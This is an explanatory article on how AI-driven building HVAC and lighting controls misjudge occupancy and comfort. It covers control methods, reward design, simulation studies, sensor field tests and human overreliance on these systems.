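# Overreliance on AI building energy management: how systems misjudge occupancy and comfort

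## How AI controls a building and how people come to depend on it

Building energy management is the control of heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting to keep a building usable without wasting energy. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for roughly 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, though the share varies considerably with climate and building type, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026). In most large buildings, a building automation system makes the hour-by-hour decisions, using sensors, controllers and software to run the HVAC and often the lights. *Building Energy Management Control Systems for Small and Medium Commercial Buildings* (Nadel, 2025) cites a 2018 US government survey in which about 70% of commercial buildings over 100,000 square feet had such a system,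 compared with 11% of those under 10,000. Occupancy sensors, which detect whether people are present, controlled the lighting in only 17% of US commercial buildings that year but in 46% of the floor space, according to the Lighting Controls Association's *DOE Profiles National Building Stock*.

Most building automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. Some now learns from data or plans ahead with a model of the building, which is what people usually mean by AI control. Both kinds depend on the same sensors, valves and operators, so they fail in many of the same ways. Someone in a cold room usually cannot tell which kind made it cold.

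### One room through a day

An office room on a winter weekday might run on settings that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) collects from several installations. Overnight, the heating setpoint, which is the controller's target temperature, is 60°F (about 16°C), a relaxed value that engineers call a setback. At 7:00 am the supervisory program, the software layer that picks setpoints, raises it to 69.8°F (21°C), and at 10:00 pm lowers it again. Because a cold room takes time to warm, the heating may have to start well before people arrive. Washington State's energy code (*WAC 51-11C-40342*) requires controls that adjust the daily start time so that each space reaches its temperature immediately before scheduled occupancy.

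A thermometer on the wall sends its reading to a local controller, which has no information about schedules or people. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint and uses the difference, called the error, to set the position of a valve or a damper. The valve controls how much hot water flows through a heating coil, and the damper, a movable plate in the duct, controls how much air enters the room. Most local controllers use proportional-integral (PI) control. One part of the output is proportional to the present error, and the other grows with the accumulated error. The second part removes the gap that proportional action alone always leaves between the room's temperature and the setpoint. If a disturbance would shift the room by Δ degrees without control, proportional action reduces the gap to Δ/(1 + G), where G is the combined gain of controller and room. With proportional action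 alone and G = 8, a 3°C drop outdoors leaves the room a third of a degree too cold for as long as the cold lasts.

A separate rule may adjust the damper for air quality. In one installation, the damper was 45% open when carbon dioxide, which people breathe out, was at or below 750 parts per million, 70% open above that and up to 900, and fully open above 900. Carbon dioxide still peaked briefly at 1,046 parts per million because this kind of rule reacts only after the air has changed.

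A room's temperature responds slowly to changes in heating. In a simulated room that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use as an illustration, the air temperature stays the same for three minutes after the heating changes, then takes 90 minutes to move 63% of the way to its new level. A bad decision can therefore go unnoticed for a good while, and a correction takes just as long to have an effect.

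Under this division of labour, if the supervisory program wrongly puts an occupied room into setback, the local controller will accurately hold the room at 60°F. The people inside will be cold, but the system may not register a fault on any device.

### Schedules, occupancy, prediction and learning

A fixed schedule, which sets temperatures by clock and calendar, can fail even though it involves no AI. ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society whose guidelines much of the industry follows, found a bug in its own setback logic. The mode was supposed to end once rooms went past the setback setpoint, but the room controllers were holding them at that setpoint, so the condition was never met. PI control, which also involves no AI, can overshoot after a restart if the heating plant is off overnight while the controller keeps running, because the accumulated error grows all night. In a simulation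 by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, eight hours of this sent the room more than 6°C past its setpoint after the restart, while a standard safeguard kept the overshoot under half a degree.

Occupancy-based control adjusts temperature, airflow or lighting based on whether people are present or how many there are. The simplest systems use a motion sensor and a timer, while newer ones use a trained model to estimate the number of people from camera images or other signals. Some energy codes require occupancy-based control. California's, as reproduced in Energy Code Ace's *Section 120.2*, requires controls in certain zones to raise the cooling setpoint within five minutes of entering "occupied-standby", when a room is scheduled to be occupied but the sensor detects nobody. The 2022 edition, also on Energy Code Ace, requires mechanical ventilation to stay off in that state while the temperature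 is between the heating and cooling setpoints. A system that mistakes an occupied room for an empty one (a false vacancy) can therefore reduce cooling and cut off fresh air while complying with the code.

Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead. At each step, typically every five to 60 minutes, the program takes in new measurements and forecasts, computes the best series of actions over the next two to 24 hours, carries out the first action and then plans again, as Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, describe it. Pritoni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, compare it to a GPS for energy, since it reroutes as conditions change. The simplest model of a room is an energy balance:

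$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sun}$$

Here T is the room temperature, C the heat that the room stores per degree, R the walls' resistance to heat flow, and the Q terms are heat from the HVAC system, from people and equipment inside, and from the sun. Q<sub>int</sub> includes the occupants' heat, so a wrong headcount makes the temperature forecast wrong. MPC plans by ordinary optimisation, so whether it counts as learning depends on its model of the building. Two-thirds of the MPC field papers in the review used linear models, commonly versions of this balance with a few more terms. Others used neural networks or regression trees, which learn the building's behaviour from data.

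In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the "agent" tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy, the rule that links situations to actions. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019) explains that the agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a future reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Trial and error in an occupied office would be slow and hard on the equipment, so every RL field paper that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed trained the agent in a simulator first. A simulator requires a model of the building, which weakens RL's usual selling point, that it needs no such model. The agent may also learn the simulator's errors about the people inside.

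MPC and RL normally work as supervisory layers above conventional control loops. In about three-quarters of residential field tests and 71% of commercial ones, the advanced controller adjusted setpoints and left the valves and dampers to those loops.

Large language models add access to text. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2023 to March 2026 and concluded that the models mainly handle language and workflow tasks, such as matching cryptic sensor names to equipment, answering operators' questions from manuals and drafting simulation models of buildings. They classed none of the studies as ready for industry adoption now, three as near-term and 63 as research only. In 12 of the 15 papers on control, the systems were tested only in simulation. The main exception is Office-in-the-Loop, a Japanese project in which a model used overhead heat maps, occupants' feedback and sensor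 data to issue setpoints for a real office over about seven and a half weeks, with people kept in the loop. Some of the studies used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have tried than to what current models could do in buildings.

### Where an error can enter

A wrong temperature or airflow can begin at any of seven points: the sensor, the occupancy estimate, the comfort estimate, the objective, the equipment, the network and the person supervising.

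Every other part of an AI building control system depends on its sensors. Drawing on two Austrian projects, *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) reports that many sensors fail silently, that calibration drifts and that timestamps from different systems may not line up. Even accurate sensors can lead to a poor occupancy estimate, because motion, carbon dioxide and camera images are all indirect evidence of how many people are in a room. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) lists the results of a wrong count: too much or too little ventilation, unstable control, and heating or cooling for empty zones.

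Comfort is harder to judge than occupancy because no wall sensor measures it. Systems use a substitute, which may be a fixed temperature, such as 20°C in winter and 24°C in summer, a formula such as Predicted Mean Vote, which estimates a group's average thermal sensation, or a model fitted to occupants' reports. If the substitute is inaccurate, the controller can hit its target exactly and still leave people uncomfortable.

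An advanced controller's objective is the quantity it minimises or maximises, usually energy or cost plus a penalty for leaving the comfort range. Designers of MPC often prefer a penalty to a strict limit because on some days no plan can satisfy a strict limit, and most RL methods do not handle strict limits easily. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too low, the controller will sacrifice comfort to save energy even when every sensor and estimate is accurate.

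Control systems have to cope when equipment breaks or people change it. At a 60,000-square-foot office that Pritoni and colleagues describe, compressors failed in two of the four rooftop units, and the MPC system adapted by using more night ventilation, which is a point in favour of prediction. But when staff closed the outdoor-air dampers against wildfire smoke, researchers had to write a special "smoke mode" so that the program would stop planning to use outside air. Networks are more fragile, because a dropped internet connection, a server restart or a retired software interface can immediately leave the optimiser without data. The field teams found these interruptions so common that people had to monitor the system constantly.

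Pritoni and colleagues call the current way of supervising AI building controls "PhD-in-the-loop", because highly trained researchers often have to watch the systems to keep them from failing. Ordinary buildings have no such researchers. According to Nadel, few firms with small and medium buildings have an energy manager, and energy may be a small part of someone's job.

Most of these errors do limited damage. Zech and colleagues point out that safety-critical failures are rare, because interlocks block dangerous states and a building's thermal mass softens the effect of mistakes. The usual results are wasted energy, discomfort and worn equipment, which a later correction does not undo.

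### Overreliance and its opposite

Research on human-AI decisions has standard terms for how people rely on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong AI output and underreliance as failing to accept a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and correcting wrong ones.

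The same paper argues that overreliance comes from people's choices about how much effort to make, rather than a fixed weakness of the mind. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change overreliance. On hard mazes, where checking the explanation took far less work than solving the maze, it reduced overreliance, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

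None of those studies took place in a building, and they are an imperfect match for building control. The maze program offers an answer and waits for a person to decide, but a building system mostly acts without asking, so the human error is more often a failure to step in. Overreliance in a building therefore means following, or leaving in place, a wrong automated decision that a person could have corrected. The argument about effort probably still applies, because an operator who doubts an occupancy estimate may have to phone a tenant or walk to another floor, while leaving the setting alone takes no effort that day.

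Rejecting good automation without justification is as real a problem as overreliance. Zech and colleagues observe that operators who distrust a system disable it, often after complaints about flickering lights or temperature swings, and that their distrust persists after the problem is fixed. A disabled controller saves no energy, however well it performed in tests. Interpreting a low rate of intervention as overreliance, or a high rate as good judgment, therefore requires knowing whether the system was right at the time.

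People can depend on the same system in different ways. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation fits the laboratory definition of overreliance, and better displays, training or more time might help. An owner who cuts maintenance staff or removes manual controls makes that decision long before any error occurs, often for sensible reasons. Nadel describes how the University of California, Davis replaced thermostats in many small buildings with networked ones, which cut energy use by 28% and let crews monitor the buildings from their phones. Such savings can make it easier for an owner elsewhere to decide that fewer people need to be on site. An owner who leaves nobody able to notice or correct an error has relied too much on the system, even if no operator has.

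An occupant with no thermostat, or one that has no effect, may notice immediately that the room is too cold but cannot accept or reject the system's setting. This occupant depends on the system without having any control over it. Calling that overreliance would blame the one party with no say in the matter, and training the occupant would not change the situation.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

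Evidence on these failures comes from simulations, sensor tests, comfort experiments, controller trials, air measurements, incident reports, interviews with operators and studies of manual override. Each type of evidence suits different questions, and much confusion comes from using one type to settle a question that needs another.

A simulation can isolate the effect of a wrong headcount by running the same day twice, once with the correct count and once with the wrong one, which is impossible in a real building. But the result is only as reliable as the model. In one of the Austrian projects, reinforcement learning had looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and reality proved larger than expected when it ran in a university building. Sensor tests and comfort experiments examine a single step, such as how often a detector misses someone, and don't show how the whole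 building would respond.

Field trials test the parts of a system together, but they are scarce. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning for heating, ventilation and air conditioning were field demonstrations. They judged that 71% of the field demonstrations they reviewed used protocols that could make the savings estimates unreliable. One reason is that heat leaks between rooms. If a controller lets one room cool overnight, the room next door loses heat to it and needs more heating, which the experiment does not count. The researchers who built the controller also tend to supervise its trial, so trials are a poor test of how it performs unsupervised.

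Incident reports show that a failure can happen in an ordinary building with ordinary staff, sometimes with harm that no experimenter would risk. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the buildings where the same system worked. They also often leave out whether the controller had learned anything or was only following a timer. Air measurements show what people in a room were breathing but seldom which decision caused it. Control logs and operators are better sources for that, and for why nobody stepped in.

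## Simulations of wrong occupancy and comfort estimates

If an optimiser wrongly treats an occupied room as empty, it can leave the occupant cold even when it chooses the best possible action for an empty room. Simulations can quantify how such a mistake affects temperature and energy use.

### How a false vacancy removes the comfort penalty

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained an RL agent to choose the heating and cooling setpoints of a simulated five-zone office. They used Sinergym, software that connects learning programs to a building simulator, and scored the agent at each step with this reward:

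$$R_t = -\rho\,\lambda_E\,P_t \;-\; (1-\rho)\,\lambda_P\,\mathrm{PPD}_t\;\mathbf{1}[\text{occupancy}_t>0]\;\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{PPD}_t>20]$$

P is the HVAC system's power in watts. PPD, the Predicted Percentage Dissatisfied, estimates the share of people who would dislike the conditions. The weight ρ, set at 0.5, sets the balance between energy and comfort, while λ<sub>E</sub> = 0.0001 and λ<sub>P</sub> = 0.1 put watts and percentages on comparable scales. Each bold **1** equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise.

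Suppose the equipment draws 5 kW and PPD is 40. The agent then loses 0.25 points for energy and 2 for discomfort, so using more energy to improve comfort is worthwhile. If the occupancy count drops to zero, the comfort term disappears at any temperature, and the agent, still calculating correctly, can improve its score only by using less energy.

Jang and colleagues took the PPD threshold of 20 from ASHRAE's guidelines. The agent receives no penalty for discomfort at or below it, so a PPD of 19 is treated the same as a PPD of 6. Just above the threshold, the penalty jumps to a full point, the same as for an extra 20 kW of power. This encourages the agent to hold occupied rooms close to the threshold if doing so saves energy, and a small error in the comfort estimate can then put people above it.

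Jang and colleagues were studying extreme weather, and their simulator supplied the true headcount. In a real building, a wrong count could cause harm in two ways. A trained agent no longer uses the reward, but it still receives the count as an input and has learned to save energy when the count is zero. If the agent keeps learning on site, a false zero also corrupts the reward, so the agent scores well for letting an occupied room get cold and becomes more likely to do it again.

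In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) still set discomfort to zero when the building's headcount was zero. When the building was occupied, they averaged PPD over the occupants, so a controller that counted twelve people in the main hall but missed one in a corner office would leave that office out of the average.

Other parts of a reward can be flawed even when the occupancy count is correct. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learning controller for heating and cooling valves. Its reward includes no bonus for using less energy than the target, because an agent could earn that bonus by keeping a valve closed and leaving the room uncomfortable. The comfort penalty reaches its maximum when a room is 2°C from its setpoint, so a room 5°C away receives the same penalty.

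### When a setback is worth the risk

A controller rarely knows for certain that a room is empty, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that somebody is there, s the value of the energy that a setback saves in an empty room, and d the cost of the same setback in an occupied one, in the same units. The expected gain from setting back is

$$(1-p)\,s - p\,d,$$

which is positive only when

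$$p < \frac{s}{s+d}.$$

If setting back an empty room saves s = 1 and setting back an occupied one causes discomfort of d = 9, the threshold is 0.1, so the controller should set back only when the chance p that somebody is in the room is below 10%. A program that picks the more likely state would set back at any probability below 50%, which is right only if the discomfort counts for no more than the energy saved. With p = 0.4 and the same values of s and d, the expected result of a setback is 0.6 − 3.6 = −3, a loss three times the most it could have saved.

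One silent reading from a motion sensor is usually too little evidence to bring the probability of occupancy below a 10% threshold. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites a 33% detection rate for such sensors when people are present and a 3% false-alarm rate. If a room starts with an even chance of being occupied, one silent reading lowers the probability only to about 41%. Six in a row would bring it just below 10% if each were independent evidence, but they are not, because someone reading quietly at 2:00 is probably still doing so at 2:05.

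The rule is only as accurate as the value of d, which depends on how long the setback lasts. A five-minute setback may not affect an occupant at all, but one that lasts all morning can make the room unusable.

### How long a mistake lasts

A room can stay cold long after the controller has corrected its mistake. Take an invented room at 21°C, with 0°C outside and a time constant of 10 hours, meaning that the room covers 63% of the gap to its final temperature in that time. If conditions stay steady, the energy balance given earlier leads to

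$$T(t) = T_{end} + (T_{start} - T_{end})\,e^{-t/10},$$

with t in hours. When a false vacancy turns the heating off, T<sub>end</sub> is 0°C, and after two hours the room has fallen to 21 × e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 17.2°C. A setback to 60°F (about 16°C) would have exactly this effect, because the heating would stay off until the room had cooled that far.

Suppose the system then detects the occupant and turns the heating to full power, which would eventually bring the room to 30°C. The room takes 10 × ln[(30 − 17.2)/(30 − 21)], or about 3.5 hours, to return to 21°C. The two-hour mistake therefore keeps the room below its setpoint for about 5.5 hours in total.

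The room recovers more slowly than it cools here because the heater has little spare power. At 21°C, the unheated room loses 2.1°C an hour, but full heating raises it by only 0.9°C an hour after offsetting heat loss. Turning up the thermostat during the recovery doesn't speed it up, since the heater is already running at full power. A heater that could hold the room at 45°C at full power would complete the recovery in about an hour and a half.

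Many homes respond more slowly than this room, so the same two-hour mistake would cause a smaller temperature drop but a longer recovery. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) cites typical residential time constants of 15 to 55 hours. At 55 hours, the temperature would fall only to about 20.3°C, but recovery would take about 4.4 hours with the same final temperature of 30°C.

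### Simulated occupancy errors, from 2017 to 2026

Researchers were measuring the effects of wrong occupancy estimates well before the current generation of AI. *A Systematic Approach for Exploring Tradeoffs in Predictive HVAC Control Systems* (Gluck, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) used 196 days of occupancy records from 235 university offices and varied two kinds of error separately. Each 10% cut in the rate of false vacancies reduced discomfort, measured as the minutes per day that a room was away from its occupant's chosen temperature, by 13–16%. Each 10% cut in the rate of false occupancies reduced energy use by 7–9%. Two predictors with equal accuracy can make opposite mistakes, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether comfort or energy use will suffer more.

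The simulation probably understates the harm from false vacancies because, once someone entered a room, the simulated system always detected them correctly until they left. An occupant could arrive to a cold office, but the system could never register the room as empty halfway through a meeting.

Jain, Kalaimani and colleagues (2018), in *Using Personal Environmental Comfort Systems*, tested how forecasting errors affect model predictive control (MPC). They simulated a five-room zone in the climate of southwestern Ontario for 25 summer days and 25 winter days. The controller planned 24 hours ahead, changing the supply air temperature every hour and the air volume every 10 minutes. The simulations used occupancy data recorded from volunteers every 30 seconds.

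The researchers replaced each day's occupancy pattern with one from another real day that differed by the required amount, because flipping random readings would have shown people in the office at 3:00 am. For a 10% error, 288 of the day's 2,880 readings had to differ. They ran 15 wrong patterns for each day at each error level, from 5% to 20%. They counted a run as acceptable if energy use stayed within 20 kWh, and discomfort within 5 percentage points, of the result with a perfect forecast.

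The same error rate could have very different effects. A forecast that wrongly put someone in one room hardly mattered at a busy hour, when the system was already serving the other four rooms, but could waste a lot of energy at night. In one example, nine of the 15 runs were acceptable at 5% error and none at 20%. Jain and colleagues also report that MPC beat a simple fixed schedule on both energy and comfort when forecasts were perfect, but became worse than the schedule as errors rose from 5% to 20%.

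They then gave each simulated occupant a desktop device with a fan and a heater that responded to the person's presence every 30 seconds. At 20% error, 95% of runs were acceptable with these devices and 83% without them. In the single example, 14 of the 15 runs remained acceptable. Fans worked better than heaters because moving air makes a person feel cooler almost immediately, while a heater has to warm the space first. On a few winter days, the system with heaters was less reliable than MPC alone.

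The result supports using a local backup that does not depend on the faulty forecast, but the exact percentages are less reliable. When Jain and colleagues checked their simulator against a real apartment room, its typical temperature error was 1.52°C, while their target comfort range was only 2°C wide. They also assumed the personal devices always detected their users correctly.

For *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control* (2026), Qaisar, Sun and colleagues filmed a research laboratory in Beijing on five days and counted the people in all 20,722 video frames by hand. They then simulated a year of the same MPC program with counts from each of five computer vision systems. All five systems first used YOLOv8 to find people in the images. Two also tracked people between frames, and two used a language model to correct doubtful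 counts.

| Source of the occupancy count | Occupied frames judged empty | Average PPD | HVAC energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | – | 10.5% | – |
| YOLOv8 alone | 1,685 | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| With DeepSORT tracking | 1,907 | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| With ByteTrack tracking | 1,503 | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| With LLaVA, which examines the images | 1,266 | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| With DeepSeek, which receives only the detector's numbers | 1,073 | 8.6% | 17.9% |

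PPD rises with the number of missed occupants across all five systems. The three systems without language models mistook empty frames for occupied ones at nearly the same rate, yet DeepSORT saved almost twice as much energy as ByteTrack. This is probably because DeepSORT missed more people and so relaxed the temperature while they were there. A manager who looked only at the energy bill would therefore prefer DeepSORT, even though it left people less comfortable.

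Even the best system would fail the 10% setback rule if the controller acted on single frames. The system missed people in only 6% of occupied frames, but 1,073 of the 2,671 frames it classified as empty, or 40%, had someone in them. The room was occupied in 86% of all frames, so even a low miss rate produced many errors among the relatively few frames classified as empty. The controller reduced this problem by pooling frames over five minutes and treating the room as occupied if the pooled count was at least one.

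The language models' instructions to prefer "conservative lower counts under uncertainty" show how easily a designer can overlook the harm of a false vacancy. A low count helps avoid wasting energy but can leave the people in the room uncomfortable. DeepSeek still reduced both kinds of error, perhaps because the camera was fixed and the number of people changed little. Qaisar and colleagues warn that the ranking could differ in larger or more varied spaces, and their simulated year reused the same five autumn days.

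### How often limits are broken, and how badly

The share of time a room spends outside its comfort limits does not show how far outside it goes. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) measured both in a comparison of three RL methods with simple rules in a simulated office and a simulated data centre. Unlike Jang and colleagues' formula, the reward in this study penalised temperatures outside the limits whether or not anyone was present.

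In the hot-climate data centre, the agent trained with TD3 often let temperatures cross the limit, though always by less than 0.7°C, because running close to the limit saved energy. The best office agent, trained with SAC, let temperatures go up to 1.6°C above the range and 2.4°C below it in a mixed climate. It adapted poorly when the target range rose from 20–23.5°C to 23–26°C for the summer. When comfort and energy were weighted equally, simple rules scored better than every reinforcement learning agent in the office, but TD3 beat the rules in the data centre.

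Kelvin-hours combine the size and duration of a breach. One kelvin-hour is a breach of one degree Celsius for one hour. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a controller that lets users set a limit in this unit, and tests it with small and large errors in the weather forecast. In the invented cold room, the shortfall below 21°C adds up to about 3.9 kelvin-hours during the two-hour mistake and another 6.3 during the recovery, after the system has detected the occupant.

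In 2025, Liang and colleagues found a similar gap between good scores and good temperatures. They trained RL agents on 23 days of records from one home and tested them on seven more days, with one of four levels of occupancy information: perfect forecasts, forecasts that were 92.5% accurate, the current state only, or none. Perfect forecasts always gave the lowest cost. The imperfect forecasts did better than the current state alone only when comfort had more than half the weight in the reward.

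Averaged over all occupancy cases and comfort weights, the RL agents let the temperature leave the 19–25°C comfort range for 10.24% of occupied time, compared with 3.13% for a simple rule that ran the system when people were home. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because the average includes versions that gave comfort very little weight, and the simple rule did not account for electricity prices. Still, it shows that a learning controller can respond well to prices and yet control temperature less well than a thermostat.

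### When the comfort estimate is wrong

Liang and colleagues' agents had no fixed comfort formula to optimise. They learned from overrides, but the overrides came from an equation. The chance that a simulated occupant would object in a 15-minute step was

$$p_{override} = \min\left[\left(\frac{T-22}{3}\right)^2,\; p_{max}\right],$$

provided that somebody was home and the controller's action differed from the one that would bring the room towards 22°C. At 1.5°C from that temperature the chance was 25%, and at 3°C it reached 100% unless p<sub>max</sub> was lower. If someone was home and made no override, the agent received a small reward.

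That reward counts an absence of complaints as comfort. When the researchers lowered p<sub>max</sub> from 1 to 0.5, the simulated people complained less often at the same temperature. The total cost fell slightly as a result, although no one was more comfortable. A real controller that learned from overrides could likewise count people as comfortable when they had given up on the thermostat or could not reach it.

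Other simulations treat the comfort estimate as correct by definition. Yang and colleagues rewarded their controller for lowering PPD and then used PPD to measure its success. The controller achieved a PPD of 7.1%, compared with 9.9% for the best competing method. However, every simulated worker wore the same amount of clothing, and the humidity and air speed never changed. The comparison therefore measures how well each controller optimised the formula, but does not test whether the formula predicts the comfort of a particular person, such as someone in a thin shirt by a window.

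### When the building changes after training

A learned model can become wrong without any change in its software if the conditions in which it is used differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a conceptual paper without new experiments, lists several causes in buildings, including hybrid work, drifting sensors, reorganised space and ageing equipment. According to the paper, models can be wrong with high confidence, and tests on data from the same period as the training data will miss the problem.

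For example, suppose a hybrid team has stayed home on Fridays for a year, so a forecasting model puts the chance of anyone coming in at 5%. Under the 10% rule, the controller sets back the office heating every Friday. The team then makes Friday an office day and changes nothing else. If the model is right about the other four days, it is still 80% accurate over the working week, but the controller leaves a full office cold every Friday until someone retrains the model or a sensor overrides the forecast.

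Sensor drift can also make a model miss people. If the model has learned that one person raises the carbon dioxide reading by 100 parts per million, it can miss that person when the sensor drifts 100 parts per million too low. One way to catch a faulty sensor is to predict its reading from other working sensors. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* points out that this requires redundant sensors, while under ASHRAE's definition of a zone, one temperature sensor can be enough. A small office with only one sensor may have no other reading to check it against.

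Altering a room can make occupancy estimates wrong even if every device works perfectly. A new partition may block a camera's view of half the desks, so the camera counts only the people in the rest of the room.

Most of the simulation evidence on distribution shift concerns weather. Manjavacas and colleagues found that agents performed best in the climate where they had trained. An agent trained in the hot climate scored about 14% worse in the cool climate than an agent trained there, though the researchers were unsure how much such differences would matter in practice. Training one agent in several climates, one after another, did not solve the problem because the agent seemed to forget the earlier ones.

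Training on a wider range of conditions may help. Jang and colleagues looked for the weather in which their agent was least certain and trained it on that weather, while keeping most of the emphasis on normal conditions. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the simulated building during training, so the agent has to handle many kinds of thermal behaviour. Its controller can only make small changes to the thermostat's setpoint, which the software keeps within a safe comfort range. That limit could protect people even when the occupancy estimate is wrong, because it does not depend on the agent having seen the problem before.

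### What simulated people do not do

Simulations can estimate the consequences of a wrong decision if events unfold as modelled, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would behave. The simulated occupants in these studies follow recorded or preset schedules and stay in the room however cold it gets. Real people put on a jumper, open a window, bring a heater from home, complain, or stay quiet because they think complaining is pointless.

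Some of these reactions would change the controller's inputs, which none of the simulations allowed for. A portable heater near the thermostat could make the room seem warm enough and reduce the heating for everyone else. If a false vacancy makes an office so cold that its occupant leaves, the room becomes empty, and the system's records will then appear to confirm its mistake.

The simulation studies also left out the operator, who might notice a suspicious setback or trust it and do nothing. Liang and colleagues came closest to including human correction, but their equation assumed the occupant could always override the system and the equipment would respond immediately. Even the energy savings may not carry over to real buildings, and *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) cites doubts that they will as one reason few buildings have adopted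 advanced controls.

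## Field tests of occupancy sensing

Many of the simulations above assumed either a perfect headcount or a chosen error rate. Tests of real sensors show how large the errors are and which people the systems miss. The sensors detect people indirectly, through signs such as movement or exhaled gas, so each one fails when someone produces too little of what it measures.

### What each sensor detects and whom it misses

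Most occupancy sensors in buildings are passive infrared sensors, which respond when a warm body moves across their field of view. Feagin, Poplawski and Day (2020) point out in *A Review of Existing Test Methods for Occupancy Sensors* that these sensors use motion as a proxy for occupancy, so someone who sits still produces no signal. According to Chu (2022), in *Performance Evaluation of HVAC-Connected Occupancy Sensor Systems*, they also need a clear line of sight, and their sensitivity drops sharply with distance. Someone reading behind a partition at the far end of an office is therefore hard to detect.

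Ultrasonic sensors emit sound too high for people to hear, then analyse the echoes. They detect smaller movements than infrared sensors do, but still detect little when a person is motionless. Cloth and foam absorb the sound, so the sensors can miss a person wearing several layers of clothing, as people tend to do when a room is too cold.

Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. A moving body changes the frequency of the reflected wave, which makes walking easy to detect, typing harder and sleeping hardest. Some experimental radars try to detect breathing, which could reveal occupants who are still. In one experiment that Feagin and colleagues describe, a volunteer sat a metre from the antennas, which is much easier than detecting a sleeper across a bedroom. Ultra-wideband radar can also detect people through walls. That improves coverage, but it could make an empty room look occupied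 when somebody is next door.

A carbon dioxide sensor can detect someone who is asleep, but only after a delay. Take an invented office of 30 cubic metres that receives 36 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour, and suppose its one occupant breathes out 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. After t minutes, the concentration has risen by

$$500\,\left(1-e^{-t/50}\right)$$

parts per million. If the system treats a rise of 100 as a sign of occupancy, it misses the person for the first 11 minutes. After a long stay, it goes on reporting somebody for about 80 minutes once the person has left. With six times as much outdoor air, perhaps from an open window, the rise would level off at about 83 and the system would never detect the person at all. Exact counts are harder still. One research team combined carbon dioxide with temperature, humidity and air pressure, and estimated only whether a room held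 nobody, one to six people, seven to 14, or more.

Wi-Fi systems estimate occupancy by detecting phones and laptops. Chu lists several errors this can cause. A phone in sleep mode can drop out of the count, someone with both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and a person who leaves without their phone still appears to be there. In a primary school, where few pupils carry a connected device, such a system might count only the teacher.

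Cameras detect people most directly, but they miss anyone hidden behind furniture, behind another person or outside the frame. They can also count people who are not there. In the Beijing laboratory study, Qaisar and colleagues instructed their image model to ignore people on screens, on posters and in reflections. They used a hand count of the people visible to the camera as the true occupancy, so failing to count someone out of view would not have registered as an error.

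Combining sensors helps if each type detects people the others miss. Manufacturers often put infrared and ultrasonic sensors in one unit, but both depend on movement, so both can miss someone who is asleep. Adding a carbon dioxide sensor would detect that person, but only after the gas builds up.

Product ratings are a poor guide to how occupancy sensors perform in the field. The main US industry test, which the National Electrical Manufacturers Association introduced in 2000, uses a floor without furniture or partitions, divided into three-foot squares. A person walks through the squares, and then a robotic arm makes 45° movements in them. The test doesn't include a person sitting still. An earlier test by the Lighting Research Center, published in 1998, also included the movement of a hand at the wrist and found that most manufacturers' claims were exaggerated, by as much as 83%.

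Chu tested a new home sensor system in a laboratory by simulating typical household routines. The system's average accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 76.4%. The lighting level, the occupants' location, an extra door near the entrance and a switched-on television affected the results, but the number of people did not.

### Time-outs and lights that go out

A motion sensor detects only movement, so the system waits for a set period without movement, called the time-out, before it treats the room as empty. A short time-out saves energy soon after people leave, but it produces a false vacancy whenever somebody sits still for longer than the time-out.

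Suppose a sensor picks up a person's movements at random, m times an hour on average, and the time-out is τ hours. The share of occupied time during which the room counts as empty is then e<sup>−mτ</sup>. For someone at a desk whose movements register every five minutes on average, the trade-off looks like this:

| Time-out | Occupied time counted as empty | False vacancies in eight hours | Extra running time after five departures |
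|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% | about 35 | 25 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 5% | about 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | about one every four days | 2 hours 30 minutes |

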